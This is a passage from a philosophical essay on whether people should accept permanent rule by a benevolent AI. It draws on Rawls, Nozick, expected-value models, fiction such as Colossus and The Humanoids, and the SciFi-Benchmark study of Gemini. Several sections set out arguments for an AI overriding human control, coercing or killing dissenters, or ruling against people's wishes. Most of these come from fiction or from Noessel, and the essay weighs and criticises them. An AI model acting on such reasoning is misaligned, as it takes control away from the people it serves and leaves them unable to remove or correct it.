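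Rawls's theory offers defenders of AI rule one argument. Pomona College's *Rawls on liberty* (2006) explains that Rawls lets a society restrict liberty for the sake of liberty in two cases, one of which is when the restriction strengthens the whole system of liberties that everyone shares. A nuclear war could destroy that system, so giving up control over weapons might strengthen the rest of it. This could justify a temporary guard if war was close and treaties had failed. It is hard to see how it could justify a permanent guard, which would never give back the liberty it took.

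Other philosophers think Rawls's rule is too strict. Brian Barry called it "outlandishly extreme". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted that people should commit never to trade away a basic liberty, even temporarily, for other benefits. Pomona College's *Hart on Rawls on Liberty* outlines this objection, which is weaker when people can't reverse the trade.

### Rights as limits on action

Robert Nozick objects to adding up gains and losses across different people. A woman may sensibly accept a painful operation to avoid worse pain later, because she is the one who benefits. When a government sacrifices one citizen for others, the person harmed is not the one who benefits. He concludes that respect for separate lives requires "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do to a person, whatever the purpose.

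These constraints apply even when violating one would prevent more violations. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, someone can stop a murderer from killing three people only by killing an innocent fourth. Nozick forbids that killing, even though it would mean fewer murders. So an AI could not defend imprisoning innocent people by showing that it had prevented many more unjust imprisonments.

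Much of an AI guard's work would respect these limits, because using force against an attacker doesn't violate the attacker's rights. Nozick defended a minimal state that protects people from force and fraud, and argued that it could grow out of competing protection companies without violating anyone's rights. The hard step in his argument is explaining why the largest company may suppress the others. An AI guard would face the same problem when it banned rival AIs whose owners had attacked nobody.

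Nozick suggests in one part of his book that people may sometimes cross the boundary of another person's rights if they fully compensate him. On that view, a benevolent ruler that left everybody better off might owe nobody anything. But a right that protects people only from overall losses doesn't protect them from interference that helps them, and Nozick also wanted to rule out paternalism. Elsewhere he treats a right as control over the choice itself, so compensation doesn't excuse taking that control away. Only this stronger kind of right gives people a complaint against a ruler that improves their lives.

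Nozick left open whether rights still hold when respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes the usual test case, in which a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless somebody tortures an innocent person. Kant held that it is better for a whole people to perish than for injustice to be done. Many philosophers who believe in strict duties find this fanatical and hold that a duty applies only until the consequences of obeying it become bad enough. On this view, torture might be wrong to save two lives but permissible to save a thousand.

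Someone with this view could refuse to give up self-government for wealth or to prevent small wars, but give it up to avoid extinction. The threshold might also be lower for a guard than for a nanny, because the guard would wrong people less. Nobody has a convincing account of where such thresholds lie, or why a thousand lives should be enough if 900 are not. AI rule adds the problem of uncertainty. A million people will certainly die in the torture case, whereas a free world in the model has a 61% chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

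### Goods that need freedom to be good

Subtracting a share of value for lost freedom may also be a mistake. If people must direct their own lives before other things can be good for them, a ruler cannot make up for lost autonomy by providing more of those things. Nozick comes close to this view in a passage quoted by Essential Scholars (2022). He says that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to an overall plan, and that only a being able to do this can have a meaningful life. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly argued that nothing can make a person's life better unless that person endorses it.

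Suppose the value of a life is its comfort multiplied by its autonomy, and that both start at 1. A ruler that tripled people's comfort and halved their autonomy would raise the value to 1.5, but one that took away all their autonomy would reduce it to 0, however much comfort it provided. If comfort and autonomy were added instead, enough comfort could always make up for the lost autonomy.

This objection is strongest against an AI that chooses people's work and partners for them. An AI guard would leave people free to plan their own lives, so the objection applies to it only if voting on war is also necessary for a good life. The strictest form of the view, that nothing is good for a person without autonomy, is also doubtful, because freedom from pain is good for babies even though they have no plan of life. Autonomy may be a condition of only some goods, such as a marriage or a career.

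### Consequentialist replies

Consequentialists, who judge actions and institutions only by their results, can reply that a nuclear war would take every liberty on Rawls's list from the people it killed, and that many survivors would probably live under martial law. Someone who cared only about freedom could therefore support a ruler. If a reliable ruler left people 80% of their freedom, and refusing the ruler gave them a 61% chance of keeping all of it and a 39% chance of keeping none, accepting the ruler would preserve more freedom on average.

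Nozick would answer that this makes freedom a goal to maximise, when it should be a limit on how people treat one another. To consequentialists, if violating rights is bad, it seems odd to forbid an act that would lead to fewer violations. One answer is that wrongs done to separate people do not add up to a larger wrong. But few people can believe the same of deaths. It would mean that there is no reason to steer a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, and that a war that killed a billion people would be no worse than one that killed a thousand.

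A second reply is that refusing to weigh freedom against peace also risks other people's lives. In the model, a parliament that turned down the AI would expose its citizens' children, who have no vote, to a 39% risk of catastrophe. Governments already trade liberty for safety when they set speed limits or impose quarantines. Rawls could accept this, since driving fast is not a basic liberty and voters can repeal a speed limit.

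The sum can also mislead consequentialists. The company that built the AI would know most about its character, but would also have the strongest reasons to think well of it. If the builders put the chance of benevolence at 90% and the truth was 70%, a ruler that seemed to score 0.72 would score only 0.56. A consequentialist might therefore support a firm rule against giving anyone power that people cannot take back, on the grounds that it would prevent more bad handovers than good ones. Critics call it irrational to follow such a rule when breaking it would do more good, but this assumes that people can recognise those occasions, which is very hard with an untested ruler.

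### The value of waiting

If AI rule would be permanent, people couldn't undo accepting it, but they may still be able to accept it later if they refuse today. Economists have studied this kind of choice since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could restore. Developing it may be a mistake even if the expected benefits exceed the costs, because waiting could reveal how much the wilderness was worth. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if people are uncertain and can learn something by waiting, but it doesn't require them to dislike risk.

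Suppose that in the original example, where catastrophe is final, people would know for certain after ten years whether the AI was benevolent. They have a 95% chance of getting through those years safely. They would then accept the AI's rule if it was benevolent, or stay free for the other 90 years if it was not. With a 90% chance that the AI is benevolent, waiting scores 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.61, or about 0.75.

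| Situation | Accept now | Wait ten years, then decide | Never accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of benevolence, 0.5% yearly risk | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 70% chance of benevolence, 0.5% yearly risk | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 90% chance, 0.5% risk, but people learn nothing and then accept | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 90% chance of benevolence, 2% yearly risk | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

Waiting helps most in the second row, where people have the most doubt about the AI. In the first row it is worth waiting up to about 17 years for the answer. In the last two rows, people should accept the AI immediately if they are going to accept it at all.

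The third row may be the realistic one, since tests of an AI that people can dismiss don't show how it would behave once they no longer could. But people could use the time to learn other things, such as whether a new treaty was holding or how much soot a nuclear war would produce. They could also give the AI limited powers that they could take back.

Extinction is also irreversible, so permanence gives people a reason to avoid both a bad ruler and a final war. How far it favours waiting depends on which is more likely to come first. But Hook thought submission had its own danger. During the Second World War, resistance movements could seek help from countries that were still free. Hook argued that a Communist government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could order a region to hand over its resistance fighters or face destruction. People who had disarmed because nobody could survive a nuclear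 war would have the same reason to obey. People who accepted an AI ruler in order to stay alive might, by their own reasoning, have to accept every later order backed by a threat. The Soviet Union never had such a monopoly, so its fall doesn't prove Hook wrong.

Waiting also makes no sense if people are about to lose the choice. The AI company employee who spoke to Teslo believed that nobody could now stop superintelligence. If so, people cannot choose to stay as free as they are today. A reader commenting on *Types of Handoff to AIs* suggests that it could well be right to give up control even while there is a serious chance that the AIs are scheming against people. In the model, an AI with only a 50% chance of benevolence scores 0.40, which is poor but higher than the score for a free world with a 10% chance of survival.

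This reasoning depends on the claim that nobody can stop superintelligence from being built. Not building it is the only alternative to a handover that Mowshowitz does not dismiss. A single engineer may be unable to prevent it, but governments and companies acting together might be able to. They would be wrong to treat their own future decisions as a fixed risk, like the chance of an earthquake.

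### Disagreements about facts and values

Two people with the same values can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose both think catastrophe would be final and score the ruler at 0.72. If one puts the yearly risk at 0.05%, she scores the free world at 0.95 and rejects the ruler. If the other puts it at 2%, he scores the free world at 0.13 and accepts the ruler. Better evidence about nuclear risk could narrow their disagreement.

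Two people who agree on all the risks can still disagree about AI rule if they value freedom differently. If the chance of benevolence is 90% and a free world is worth 0.61, someone who thinks that losing freedom would take away a tenth of the value of people's future would value AI rule at 0.81 and prefer it. Someone who puts the loss at two-fifths would value AI rule at 0.54 and prefer the free world.

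| Question | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophic war if people stay free, and could treaties reduce the risk? | Facts |
| Would this AI pursue the aims its builders intended? | Facts |
| Are those aims good for people? | Partly facts, but mainly values |
| How much would survive a war? | Facts about soot, harvests and recovery, and values about how much unborn generations count |
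| How much is lost when people cannot remove their ruler? | Facts about how they would live, and values about self-government |
| May anyone override basic liberties or rights to prevent a disaster? | Values |
| Would people learn enough by waiting, and could they still choose afterwards? | Facts |

People who disagree about values may still agree on what to do. A consequentialist who gave an AI only a 70% chance of being benevolent would refuse to make it a permanent ruler, and so would a follower of Rawls. They could campaign for the same treaty. Strong evidence that the AI was benevolent might change the consequentialist's mind, but the follower of Rawls would still object that nobody could remove it.

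## Why fiction usually rejects AI rule, and whether that is evidence

Many people first encounter the idea of AI rule in a film or novel whose author has already weighed peace against freedom. In the best-known stories, a computer takes over, people suffer, and a hero tries to destroy the computer. Whether these stories should count against real AI rule depends on how and why so many authors come to reject it.

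### Four stories that reject AI rule

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), an inventor named Sledge builds small black robots called humanoids to prevent another war like the one that destroyed his planet. Their orders are to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They reach a small town, offer their services free, and soon ruin Underhill, who sells simpler robots. They forbid anything that might injure anyone, and operate on the brains of people who object. After Sledge tries to stop them, they operate on him too, and he says he is happy but has no memory of his past. Underhill ends the story sitting with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

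Williamson gives readers two reasons to recoil, the idleness and the surgery. Someone who would gladly give up work might still find the surgery horrifying, so a reader's disgust at the whole story doesn't show how bad the idleness would be by itself.

In Ira Levin's novel *This Perfect Day* (1970), a computer called UniComp decides where people live, what work they do and whom they marry. Monthly drugs keep them docile, and at about 62 they receive a fatal dose. There is no war or hunger. The hero, Chip, reaches the computer and discovers that a hidden group of humans has been running the world through it and living in luxury. Their leader, Wei, admits before he dies that he enjoyed having control. Chip blows UniComp up. The novel therefore condemns a human dictatorship that uses a computer, although readers may remember it as a warning about the computer.

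In the *Star Trek* episode "The Return of the Archons" (1967), a leader named Landru saved a planet from war 6,000 years before the story and left behind a computer to govern it. The inhabitants are placid except during a violent "Festival", and the computer absorbs anyone who resists into a collective mind. Captain Kirk persuades it that it has harmed the people by destroying their creativity, and it destroys itself. A colleague who stays behind cheerfully reports domestic quarrels and fist fights, but no character asks whether the wars will start again. When Spock remarks that humanity has often wished for a world as peaceful as Landru's, Kirk answers that people were "just lucky" never to get it.

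In the film *I, Robot* (2004), a computer called VIKI concludes that humans will cause their own extinction if left alone. It sends household robots to impose a curfew, and they attack people who resist. A detective, Del Spooner, destroys VIKI. Nobody in the film checks whether its forecast was right, and few viewers will care about the forecast once VIKI has started a battle in the streets.

### Stories that accept AI rule or leave the matter open

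VIKI's reasoning comes from Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), where it leads to something much gentler. Four computers called Machines manage the world's economy. They appear to be making small mistakes, which happen to harm members of an anti-Machine movement. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the mistakes are deliberate. The Machines have concluded that they must protect humanity as a whole, and that this requires them to stay in charge. They deprive their opponents of jobs and contracts but kill nobody.

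The elected head of the world government is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because economic and natural forces that people didn't understand had always decided that future. Calvin's reply is less convincing than Asimov makes it sound. People learned to predict famines and soften recessions, but the Machines work against those who try to control them, which no drought or recession ever did.

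Asimov returned to the subject in "The Life and Times of Multivac" (1975), in which a man destroys a computer that has ruled kindly. He and his friends seem to realize only afterwards what they have lost.

*The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951) is more favourable to machine rule than almost any other film. An alien named Klaatu lands in Washington and announces that other planets have ended war by creating a police force of robots, which obey no masters and cannot be turned off (Scifist, *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, 2020). Klaatu says this arrangement does not mean "giving up any freedom, except the freedom to act irresponsibly" (Playing in the World Game, *My favorite farewell speech*, 2013). He compares the robots to the policemen whom people's ancestors hired to enforce their laws. He adds that how people run their planet is "no concern of ours", but that if they extend their violence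 to other worlds, the robots will reduce Earth to a cinder (Booker Horror, *The Day the Earth Stood Still*).

The robots are AI rulers only in a narrow sense, since they enforce a single prohibition. Klaatu threatens far more destruction than Colossus carries out, because he would burn a whole planet, including everyone who had opposed the attack. Yet the film presents him as wise and gentle. He befriends a boy, while frightened soldiers shoot him on arrival and later kill him. Kozlovic (2014), in *Robert Wise's The Day the Earth Stood Still (Part II)*, reads him as a Christ figure because he dies and rises again before delivering his message. In his main show of force, he briefly stops the world's electricity but spares hospitals and aircraft in flight. The film ends before any planet disobeys, so the audience never sees the robots punish one.

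In Williamson's sequel, *The Humanoids* (1949), a physicist named Clay Forester fights the humanoids with the help of people who have psychic powers. He loses, the humanoids alter his mind, and he wakes 30 years later with no wish to resist. *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991) records that Williamson meant to write a tragedy told by people brainwashed into believing they were happy. He saw reviews from about 50 newspapers, and no two reviewers understood the ending the same way. Forester's gratitude could come from wisdom or from damage to his mind, and anyone who has to judge a ruler by its subjects' contentment faces the same difficulty.

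The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks favoured AI much more strongly. Banks (1994) begins *A Few Notes on the Culture* by warning that the Culture, the civilisation in many of his novels, doesn't really exist. Its people have no money and no need to work, and they can switch off pain. According to *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* in The New Atlantis, vastly intelligent AIs called Minds "govern the worlds" where these people live. Banks describes the AIs as partners of humans and insists that the Culture exploits neither people nor machines.

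He also saw that people might not feel needed there. They hate to feel exploited, he wrote, "but they also hate to feel useless". His solution is an organisation called Contact, which does good works among less fortunate civilisations and lets citizens feel useful vicariously. In interviews published by Roberts (2014), Banks discussed the Culture's artists, who create for pleasure because they know that almost any Mind could do better.

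Whether the Minds rule the Culture is debatable. Citizens hold referendums and can leave, but they could never defeat the Minds, so their votes count only because the Minds respect them. Sparrow would probably call the citizens well-kept pets. Banks did not share these doubts, and when asked how far his writing endorsed the Culture's point of view, he answered "probably too much". He hoped that people might one day invent AIs "smarter and more decent than we are".

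Neal Shusterman's *Scythe* novels, which began in 2016, reverse the usual division between the good human and the bad machine. An AI called the Thunderhead has replaced governments and ended hunger, disease and involuntary death. Humans kept only the power to kill, and gave it to an order of "scythes" who choose people to die so that the population does not grow too fast. The Thunderhead does most of its work well, but it may not interfere with the scythes. Some of them become corrupt and kill for pleasure, and the catastrophe comes from their order.

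### How far the claim holds

Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of stories about AI rule, so the claim that fiction usually rejects it is an impression. It is most accurate for film and television, where *The Day the Earth Stood Still* is a rare exception. The tendency is weaker in novels and short stories, where some of the best-known authors portray AI rule favorably.

| Story | What the ruler does to people who resist | Author's verdict |
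|---|---|---|
| "With Folded Hands" | Operates on their brains | Rejects |
| *This Perfect Day* | Drugs them or isolates them on islands | Rejects |
| "The Return of the Archons" | Absorbs them into a collective mind | Rejects |
| *I, Robot* (film) | Confines or attacks them | Rejects |
| *The Humanoids* | Alters their minds until they agree | Meant as tragedy, but readers disagreed |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Costs them jobs and contracts | Leans towards acceptance |
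| *The Day the Earth Stood Still* | Threatens to destroy planets that attack others | Accepts |
| The Culture novels | Lets them leave | Accepts, with some doubts |
| The *Scythe* novels | Watches them and stops talking to them | Mostly accepts |

The rulers in all these stories have more power than the people they govern, so power alone can't explain why authors judge them differently. How they treat dissenters is a better predictor. Authors mostly condemn rulers who attack their opponents or tamper with their minds, and are kinder to rulers who leave people's thoughts alone. In Banks's *Excession*, the other Minds shun a ship that reads people's minds without permission. Klaatu's robots are the exception, perhaps because they only threaten violence. Fiction is therefore better evidence of which forms of AI rule people find repellent than of whether they would object to every form.

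### Why plots favour rebellion

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how people imagine AI, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They found four hopes, each paired with a fear: long life with losing one's humanity, ease with becoming obsolete, gratified desires with drifting apart from one another, and power over others with an uprising. They argue that whether people expect the hope or the fear depends on control over the machines. If they are right, stories about AI rule will tend toward the fears, because the people in them have given up control from the outset. In Underhill's town, for example, people get all the ease they could want, but Underhill becomes obsolete.

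Writers also need conflict. Williamson told McCaffery that fiction nearly always requires it, and that most mature fiction sets individuals against their society. A kind and competent ruler with contented subjects offers very little conflict, so authors who approve of AI rule must find it elsewhere. Banks told Roberts that he first invented the Culture because he had a formidable warrior for a hero and needed someone decent to employ him. Most of the Culture novels concern its dealings with harsher societies. Shusterman put the scythes outside the Thunderhead's control, which gave his heroes something to fight.

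A hero must also be able to act, but a superintelligence would probably win any contest. The writer can let the hero win anyway, as Kirk does by arguing with a computer, or end the story in defeat, as Williamson did. The designer Christopher Noessel complains in Sci-fi Interfaces' *Report Card* that Hollywood likes humans to beat an evil robot through the power of the human spirit, which usually makes no sense. Neither ending leaves much room for a hero who reasonably accepts the ruler's offer.

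The main benefit of AI rule is also very hard to show on screen, because a camera can film a robot breaking down a door but not a war that never happened. Landru's war ended 6,000 years before Kirk arrived, and readers learn of the destruction of Sledge's planet only through his memories. Klaatu had an advantage because his audience in 1951 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and already feared the next war.

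Many authors add cruelty that the peace did not require. UniComp could have prevented wars without killing people at 62, and Landru's computer could have done so without a night of violence. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the Soviets are already trying to restore the link between the two machines when the missile hits Siberia, so people die because the deadline was unreasonable. Such details quickly turn the audience against the ruler. They also mix up whether a ruler is cruel with whether anyone should rule in that way at all.

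Cold War writers could base the cruelty in their stories on real examples. In Levin's world, children sing a rhyme that honours Marx beside Christ, and people must confess each other's faults every week. The critic M. Keith Booker has compared Landru's planet with Stalinism. Isabella Hermann goes further in *Artificial Intelligence in Fiction* (2023), arguing that AI in science fiction is mostly a metaphor for human and political problems, and that it is a mistake to read it literally as a forecast. On this reading, Levin and Roddenberry were really criticising human governments. The period alone doesn't explain the rejections, though, because Asimov's story and Klaatu's speech also date from the early Cold War, only a few years after the United Nations had debated Baruch's plan.

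The reason can also be personal. Williamson spent his first three years on a remote ranch in Mexico, in a house with a mud floor and no door. His mother feared scorpions and mountain lions and kept him in a crib for too long. He told McCaffery that he felt trapped by people "whom I couldn't hate because I loved them", and that this left him with a deep distrust of benevolent protection, which he later projected onto the humanoids. The scorpions were real, so his mother's protection was neither foolish nor unkind, but it continued after he needed to get out and crawl, and the complaint against the humanoids is similar.

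### Noessel's evaluation of Colossus

Critics usually take Colossus as a warning. The writer Cynthia Scott, for example, calls the film a cautionary tale. In a series of posts on Sci-fi Interfaces in 2019, Noessel considered the machine's side of the argument too. He objects that the film presents the machine as just another brutal dictator and leaves out the fact that its peace works. He points out that after the last scene, no more soldiers will come home in body bags. He adds that America could redirect 20% of its economic output to better things. That figure is too high, since the American military budget in 1970 was about 8% of output.

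His longer analysis, *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, compares the deaths such a machine might cause with those caused by war, which has killed between 150 million and a billion people in human history. He writes that for a machine that thinks in numbers, killing a million people to save another billion would be a "fantastic rate of return".

This comparison needs a time limit, because nobody knows how many people future wars would have killed. Even so, at the 2025 rate of deaths from organised violence, peace under Colossus would make up for a million deaths in about four years. The weakness is Noessel's choice of comparison, because the billion lives saved cannot justify the extra deaths if Colossus could have had the same peace by killing fewer people. It could, for instance, have given the Soviets another hour to restore the link. An AI that used only as much force as it needed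 would be much easier to defend.

Noessel also asks when people already accept harm for someone's own good. They let doctors stick needles into them, intervene when an addict is in danger, and act on behalf of a person who has passed out from smoke. His main example is a toddler stumbling towards a busy road. Snatching the child back may be rough and will make the child cry, but it is "the only acceptable choice". Colossus may see humanity the same way. Noessel compares the scientific community to a superintelligence to show that people sometimes ignore overwhelming evidence of danger. Scientists have warned clearly about climate change and explained what to do, but many governments and companies have resisted.

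The toddler comparison fits some of what Colossus does, since taking the missiles away from two frightened governments is a little like pulling a child from the road. But the child who gets bruised is also the one who is saved, while the people killed in the Siberian town got nothing in return, and most of them had no control over any missile. Climate change is also an awkward precedent, because scientists mostly respond to resistance by publishing more evidence and trying to persuade voters. That is slow, but it lets other people find the scientists' mistakes.

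Noessel does not want human rulers to borrow his argument. He says coercion is slightly more acceptable from a superintelligence because it would foresee dangers better than people do, could test many plans before choosing one, and would have no selfish interest in power. He acknowledges that all three are assumptions, and people would have to establish them before relying on them. He also notes that the film offers little evidence even of the machine's intelligence. Colossus switches to a backup system after a power failure, and Forbin reports some impressive physics, but viewers mostly have to take Forbin's word for it.

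Noessel thinks one of Colossus's main failures is that it never explains itself. A humane AI would use some of its immense resources to show people what it foresaw, why it was certain and what would happen under other plans, just as an adult who had to handle a toddler roughly would comfort the child and explain why. Colossus only makes demands and kills people when they do not comply. Explaining itself would take a superintelligence almost no effort, and it might persuade enough people to make force unnecessary. It would also give them a chance to spot an error. Refusing to explain would be a bad sign, but an explanation would not prove that an AI was benevolent, because people might be unable to follow the argument and a clever ruler could invent a false one.

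He also points out that humans reduced the nuclear threat without Colossus. The American arsenal peaked at 31,255 warheads two years before the film's production and had fallen to about 3,800 by 2019. Noessel credits public education, years of diplomacy, some fearmongering and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. He concludes that the machine's measures "were not necessary". That is true with hindsight, but he adds that people only narrowly survived. If their survival depended on one officer's judgement, the outcome shows that free people could survive the Cold War, not that they were likely to. Petrov's case also counts against automatic control of weapons, because a machine relying on its sensors might have reported an attack.

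### Colossus without the killings

Noessel suggests that someone play out several versions of what happens after the film and compare the results. Changing the events of the film itself would be as useful. In one such version, Colossus could shoot down both missiles, lock the launch systems and let the technicians' sabotage fail without punishing them. It would need abilities that it lacks in the film, where missiles are almost its only means of coercion. Some of its brutality therefore comes from its tools, and viewers can learn little from that brutality about an AI that could disable a weapon without blowing it up.

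This Colossus murders nobody, but it still keeps Forbin under guard and plans to move 500,000 people off Crete. If it also freed Forbin, left the people of Crete where they are, explained its decisions in public and stayed out of everyone's private life, its broadcast would promise plenty without threatening anyone with "unburied death". Its only warning would be to governments, that their weapons will no longer work.

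Several objections to Colossus's rule hold regardless of how many people it has killed. Nobody has authorised it to govern. People cannot tell whether it will stay mild, and they cannot dismiss it if it doesn't. Forbin could still refuse to love it on the grounds that he and everyone else now live by its permission. But these objections about authority, trust and permanence would probably move an audience less than two technicians dying in front of Forbin.

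Viewers would probably disagree about this version. Those who switched to Colossus's side would find they had mainly objected to the killings, while those who still sided with Forbin would have a deeper objection to being ruled. Sargent's film does not separate the two groups, because it gives both good reason to want Colossus gone.

### What a story can be evidence for

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, warned in 2007 against what he called generalising from fictional evidence. People would begin a discussion of AI by mentioning *The Matrix* or *The Terminator*, as though these films were past cases to learn from. But authors choose events that make a good story. A forecaster can spread her confidence over many possible outcomes, whereas a novelist has to pick one and describe it vividly. The vivid detail makes that outcome easy to remember, so it seems likely. Yudkowsky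 objected to this way of reasoning even though he thinks machines far more capable than people could be extremely dangerous.

The number of hostile stories is weak evidence that AI rule would be bad, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose authors would condemn AI rule in 80% of their stories if it were bad and in 75% if it were good, since they need conflict in either case. A reader who thought it 50% likely that AI rule was bad should raise that to only about 52% after one condemning story. Ten such stories would raise it to about 66% if each author had investigated the matter independently, but they did not. The hero who talks a tyrannical computer to death became a cliché after Captain Kirk did it in *Star Trek*, so many later stories are closer to copies than to new evidence.

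Stories can be better evidence of what is possible than of what is likely. Williamson's *The Humanoids* shows that a machine ordered to guard people from harm need not be good for them, because brain surgery that makes people safe and happy is consistent with the order. One imagined case is enough to show this, however unlikely it is. The writer Frederik Pohl reported that Minsky considered the novel the best non-technical description of how real AI was likely to behave. Banks's Culture novels show that he could imagine decent Minds, which nobody had denied, but they cannot reassure people in the same way because he could make the Minds decent just by writing that they were.

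Philosophers use invented cases for another purpose, to find out what people value. Luck's two futures differ only in whether the AI can stop humanity from committing an atrocity, so a preference for one must come from that difference. Nozick's experience machine likewise tries to hold pleasure fixed while removing contact with reality. These cases don't need to be realistic, just as a physicist's frictionless surface doesn't.

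By this standard, most stories about AI rule are poor experiments. Levin changes his characters' freedom, drugs, lifespan and the honesty of their rulers at once. Comparing stories helps a little. Asimov's Machines and VIKI both put humanity ahead of individuals and take control secretly, but the Machines demote people, while VIKI attacks them. The two works' different verdicts suggest that the methods matter a great deal. But the comparison is far from controlled, because one work is a conversation between two experts and the other is an action film that grew out of an unrelated murder mystery before the studio attached Asimov's title.

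Novels can supply the detail that philosophers' short examples leave out. Readers of those examples fill the gaps from their own experience, as did the students who feared that Nozick's machine would break down. A novel can show how an arrangement feels after ten years, to a surgeon as well as to a bored teenager. The philosopher Noël Carroll argued in 2002 that some novels work as thought experiments because they contrast characters who have a virtue to different degrees. A novel about a mild AI guard could do this with characters who have lost different amounts of freedom. Writers have produced few such novels, probably because peace is hard to dramatise.

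### Whether stories change opinions

Even if stories are weak evidence, they may shape what voters and engineers think. Calvert Jones and Celia Paris (2018) ran three experiments on dystopian fiction such as *The Hunger Games*. Participants who read or watched it were about eight percentage points more likely than others to say that radical acts, such as armed rebellion, could be justified. Violent action scenes without a dystopia did not have the same effect. The fiction did not reduce participants' trust in their actual government, so it seems to have affected their views on resisting tyrants more than their judgment of who is a tyrant.

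Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to weapons that choose their own targets. The films may not be the cause, because people who already dislike such weapons might be drawn to films about them. Fiction can also make machines more appealing. Martina Mara and Markus Appel (2015) had some visitors read a short science fiction story and others a factual leaflet before meeting a human-like robot. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie.

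Cave, Kate Coughlan and Dihal (2019) asked 1,078 people in Britain about eight common ideas of what AI might bring, four hopeful and four fearful. Only the ideas that AI would make daily life easier and help people live longer caused more excitement than concern. Fiction has a similar balance, but writers and the public may simply share the same worries. None of these studies tested a story about benevolent AI rule. "The Evitable Conflict" might make readers more willing to accept such a ruler, or it might alarm them because Calvin is so calm about it.

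### A test that used science fiction on a language model

Language models learn from huge collections of text that include many of these stories and discussions of them, so researchers have studied how the models respond to them. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a version of Google's Gemini to recall moments from 824 films, series, novels and science books in which an AI or robot made an important decision, and to turn them into 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers, some good and some bad. Three people then judged 264 answers to 51 questions from six works, including *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *WALL-E*. The main results use the 189 answers on which all three agreed.

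| What the researchers tested | Agreement with the human judges |
|---|---|
| Decisions that the machines made in the stories | 21.2% |
| Random answers | 52.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro without written rules | 79.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with its best set of rules | 95.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro without rules, told to swap good and bad | 23.3% |

Fictional machines did much worse than chance. That fits the view that writers choose bad decisions because good ones make dull scenes, and Sermanet and colleagues warn that the need to entertain may bias the stories. The bias carried over into the rules the model derived from them. For example, the model used *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot", to produce a rule against starting violence towards humans "unless in immediate self-defense". A later round of automatic editing closed this loophole.

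The gap between 21.2% and 79.4% doesn't show that real AI behaves better than fictional AI, because the two figures measure different things. The researchers scored fictional machines on what they did, but scored Gemini on whether it could tell a desirable answer from an undesirable one, a test that a dishonest official could pass. They also used only three judges, and keeping only unanimous answers probably removed the hardest cases. They go too far when they suggest that a broadly capable AI would naturally have the common sense to avoid disastrous misreadings of its orders.

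The model also got some stories wrong. In *The Terminator*, the defence computer Skynet attacks humanity because it sees people as a threat to itself, but in Gemini's version it feels no malice and plans a nuclear strike "to preserve life on this planet". All three judges still rejected the strike and approved of answers in which Skynet explained its concerns to humanity and proposed to cooperate, much as Noessel wanted Colossus to do.

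Misunderstood instructions (14.8%) and "utilitarian calculation" (14.6%) were the most common reasons for bad decisions that the model identified across 783 works. The second label covers machines that, like VIKI, accept harm to some people for a greater good. The label doesn't establish that such reasoning is always a mistake, and much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents of AI rule is about whether it is. The judges' answers don't settle this either. People can easily agree that Skynet should not bomb cities, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether a machine that could end war without killing anyone should do so against people's wishes.
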